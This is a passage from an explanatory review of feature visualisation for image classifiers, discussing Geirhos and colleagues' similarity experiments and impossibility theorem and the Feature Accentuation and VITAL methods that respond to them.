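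Someone has to build this deception, as with the tampered Grad-CAM heatmaps, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that an auditor who knew about a particular trick could easily detect it. They then tested whether an ordinary GoogLeNet also processes visualisations and photographs differently. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. For ten classes, with ten visualisations each, they measured the rank correlation between the activations of visualisations and photographs in every layer. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

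They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion is broader than the experiment, which covered one visualisation method and the class units of one network. Low similarity also has an explanation that doesn't count against the method. Its supporters had argued in 2017 that optimisation isolates the causes of a response from things that only accompany them. An optimised image with whiskers and no sofa would then differ from photographs of cats in many units that have no influence on "cat". This explanation works less well for the middle layers, where detectors for parts such as paws should respond to both the optimised image and the photographs.

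A reviewer suggested that the visualisations might fail because they look unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which has no ImageNet categories. In most layers, photographs of the same class from these collections were much more alike than visualisations and photographs were. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the failure, although visualisations may be further from ImageNet than either collection.

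### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the problem remains even when the search is perfect. They treated a unit as a function f from images to activations and assumed a perfect visualisation, which gives the images with the highest and lowest activations and both values. They then asked how well anyone could use this information to predict f(x) for another image x.

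A guess halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem states that no rule for reading visualisations can guarantee anything better. For every f there is another function f′ with the same visualisations for which the rule's largest error is at least

(f′_max − f′_min)/2

To see why, suppose both functions have one input and are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and then rises steeply, while the second reaches 1 by x = 0.1 and stays there. They have the same extremes, but at x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction from the extremes alone is off by at least ½ for one of them.

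The result holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained to minimise an average loss, and for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, the guaranteed error is half as large. Reliable prediction is possible for constant functions and straight lines with a single input, and partly possible for functions that change slowly enough, but a unit deep in a classifier is none of these.

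This worst-case theorem shows that a deceptive f′ exists, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training tends to produce one. In earlier experiments, people who had seen a unit's visualisations could tell better than chance which of two photographs excited it more. This is consistent with the theorem, since people's guesses may happen to suit the units that training produces. The theorem also extends to the natural images that excite a unit most, so it gives no reason to prefer those to synthetic ones. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation alongside other methods to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

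### Replies to the objection

*Feature Accentuation* answers the empirical part by starting from a real photograph x₀ instead of noise. It strengthens the chosen feature while keeping the activations of an earlier layer φ_ℓ close to those of the photograph:

maximise φ(x) · v − λ‖φ_ℓ(x) − φ_ℓ(x₀)‖

At each step, the method applies the same random crops and noise to both images. The result looks like the photograph with the feature exaggerated. In one example, a network had mistaken a barber shop for a truck, and strengthening "truck" turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck.

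The method can also draw features that are not in the photograph. Strengthening "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana produces bus-like details, even though the iguana suppresses that class. The study therefore uses a heatmap as an opacity mask, so that changes show only where the feature was already active. It scales the heatmap by values from many photographs rather than by its own maximum, so a photograph without the feature can get an almost blank mask. The combination depends on the heatmap being right, so all the doubts about the faithfulness of heatmaps apply to it too.

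Accentuated images passed the similarity check, and even correlated better with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another. This is partly to be expected, because the method starts from a photograph and penalises departures from its activations. An image pushed towards the centre of a class will also tend to resemble the members more than they resemble each other, as an average does. Starting from a photograph does not by itself prevent tampering. Geirhos and colleagues found that their silent components still produced near-identical pictures when the search began with a natural image, though they did not test the added penalty.

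The study also tested whether the images help people predict which of two photographs excites a feature. Participants were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with photographs that strongly excite the feature and 58.4% with accentuated images. The study reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but the standard errors are about 5 points, so the 2.5-point lead over photographs is weak evidence that accentuation helps more.

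*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes one of the two ways forward that Geirhos and colleagues had suggested and abandons maximisation. It searches for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real reference images. In each channel, it sorts both sets of values, pairs them by rank, and minimises the squared differences. Suppose a channel has the values 6, 1, 0, 0 for the references and 5, 4, 4, 0 for the generated image. The mean squared difference is (1 + 9 + 16 + 0)/4 = 6.5, mostly because the generated image repeats a pattern that occurs only once in the references, a repetition that activation maximisation would have rewarded.

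For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues use LRP to weight each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit. Without this step, a picture for an ear detector might include grass, because animals with ears often stand on grass. By starting LRP from a mixture of units, they can also picture the directions that CRAFT finds.

VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than those of MACO, a leading method based on maximisation. For a ResNet-50, CLIP identified the class in 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's pictures as closer to the class name or to a unit's reference images, and described them in terms closer to the correct class.

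None of these measures shows that the picture contains what the unit responds to. For class units, the references are photographs of that class, so a picture that matches them well will include things typical of the class, whether or not the head uses them. Görgün and colleagues' main experiments omit the layer-by-layer similarity check, and passing it would mean little for a method designed to match hidden activations. Geirhos and colleagues had already described a case that their check would miss. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a picture of a cow on grass passes as an explanation of a unit that responds only to the grass.
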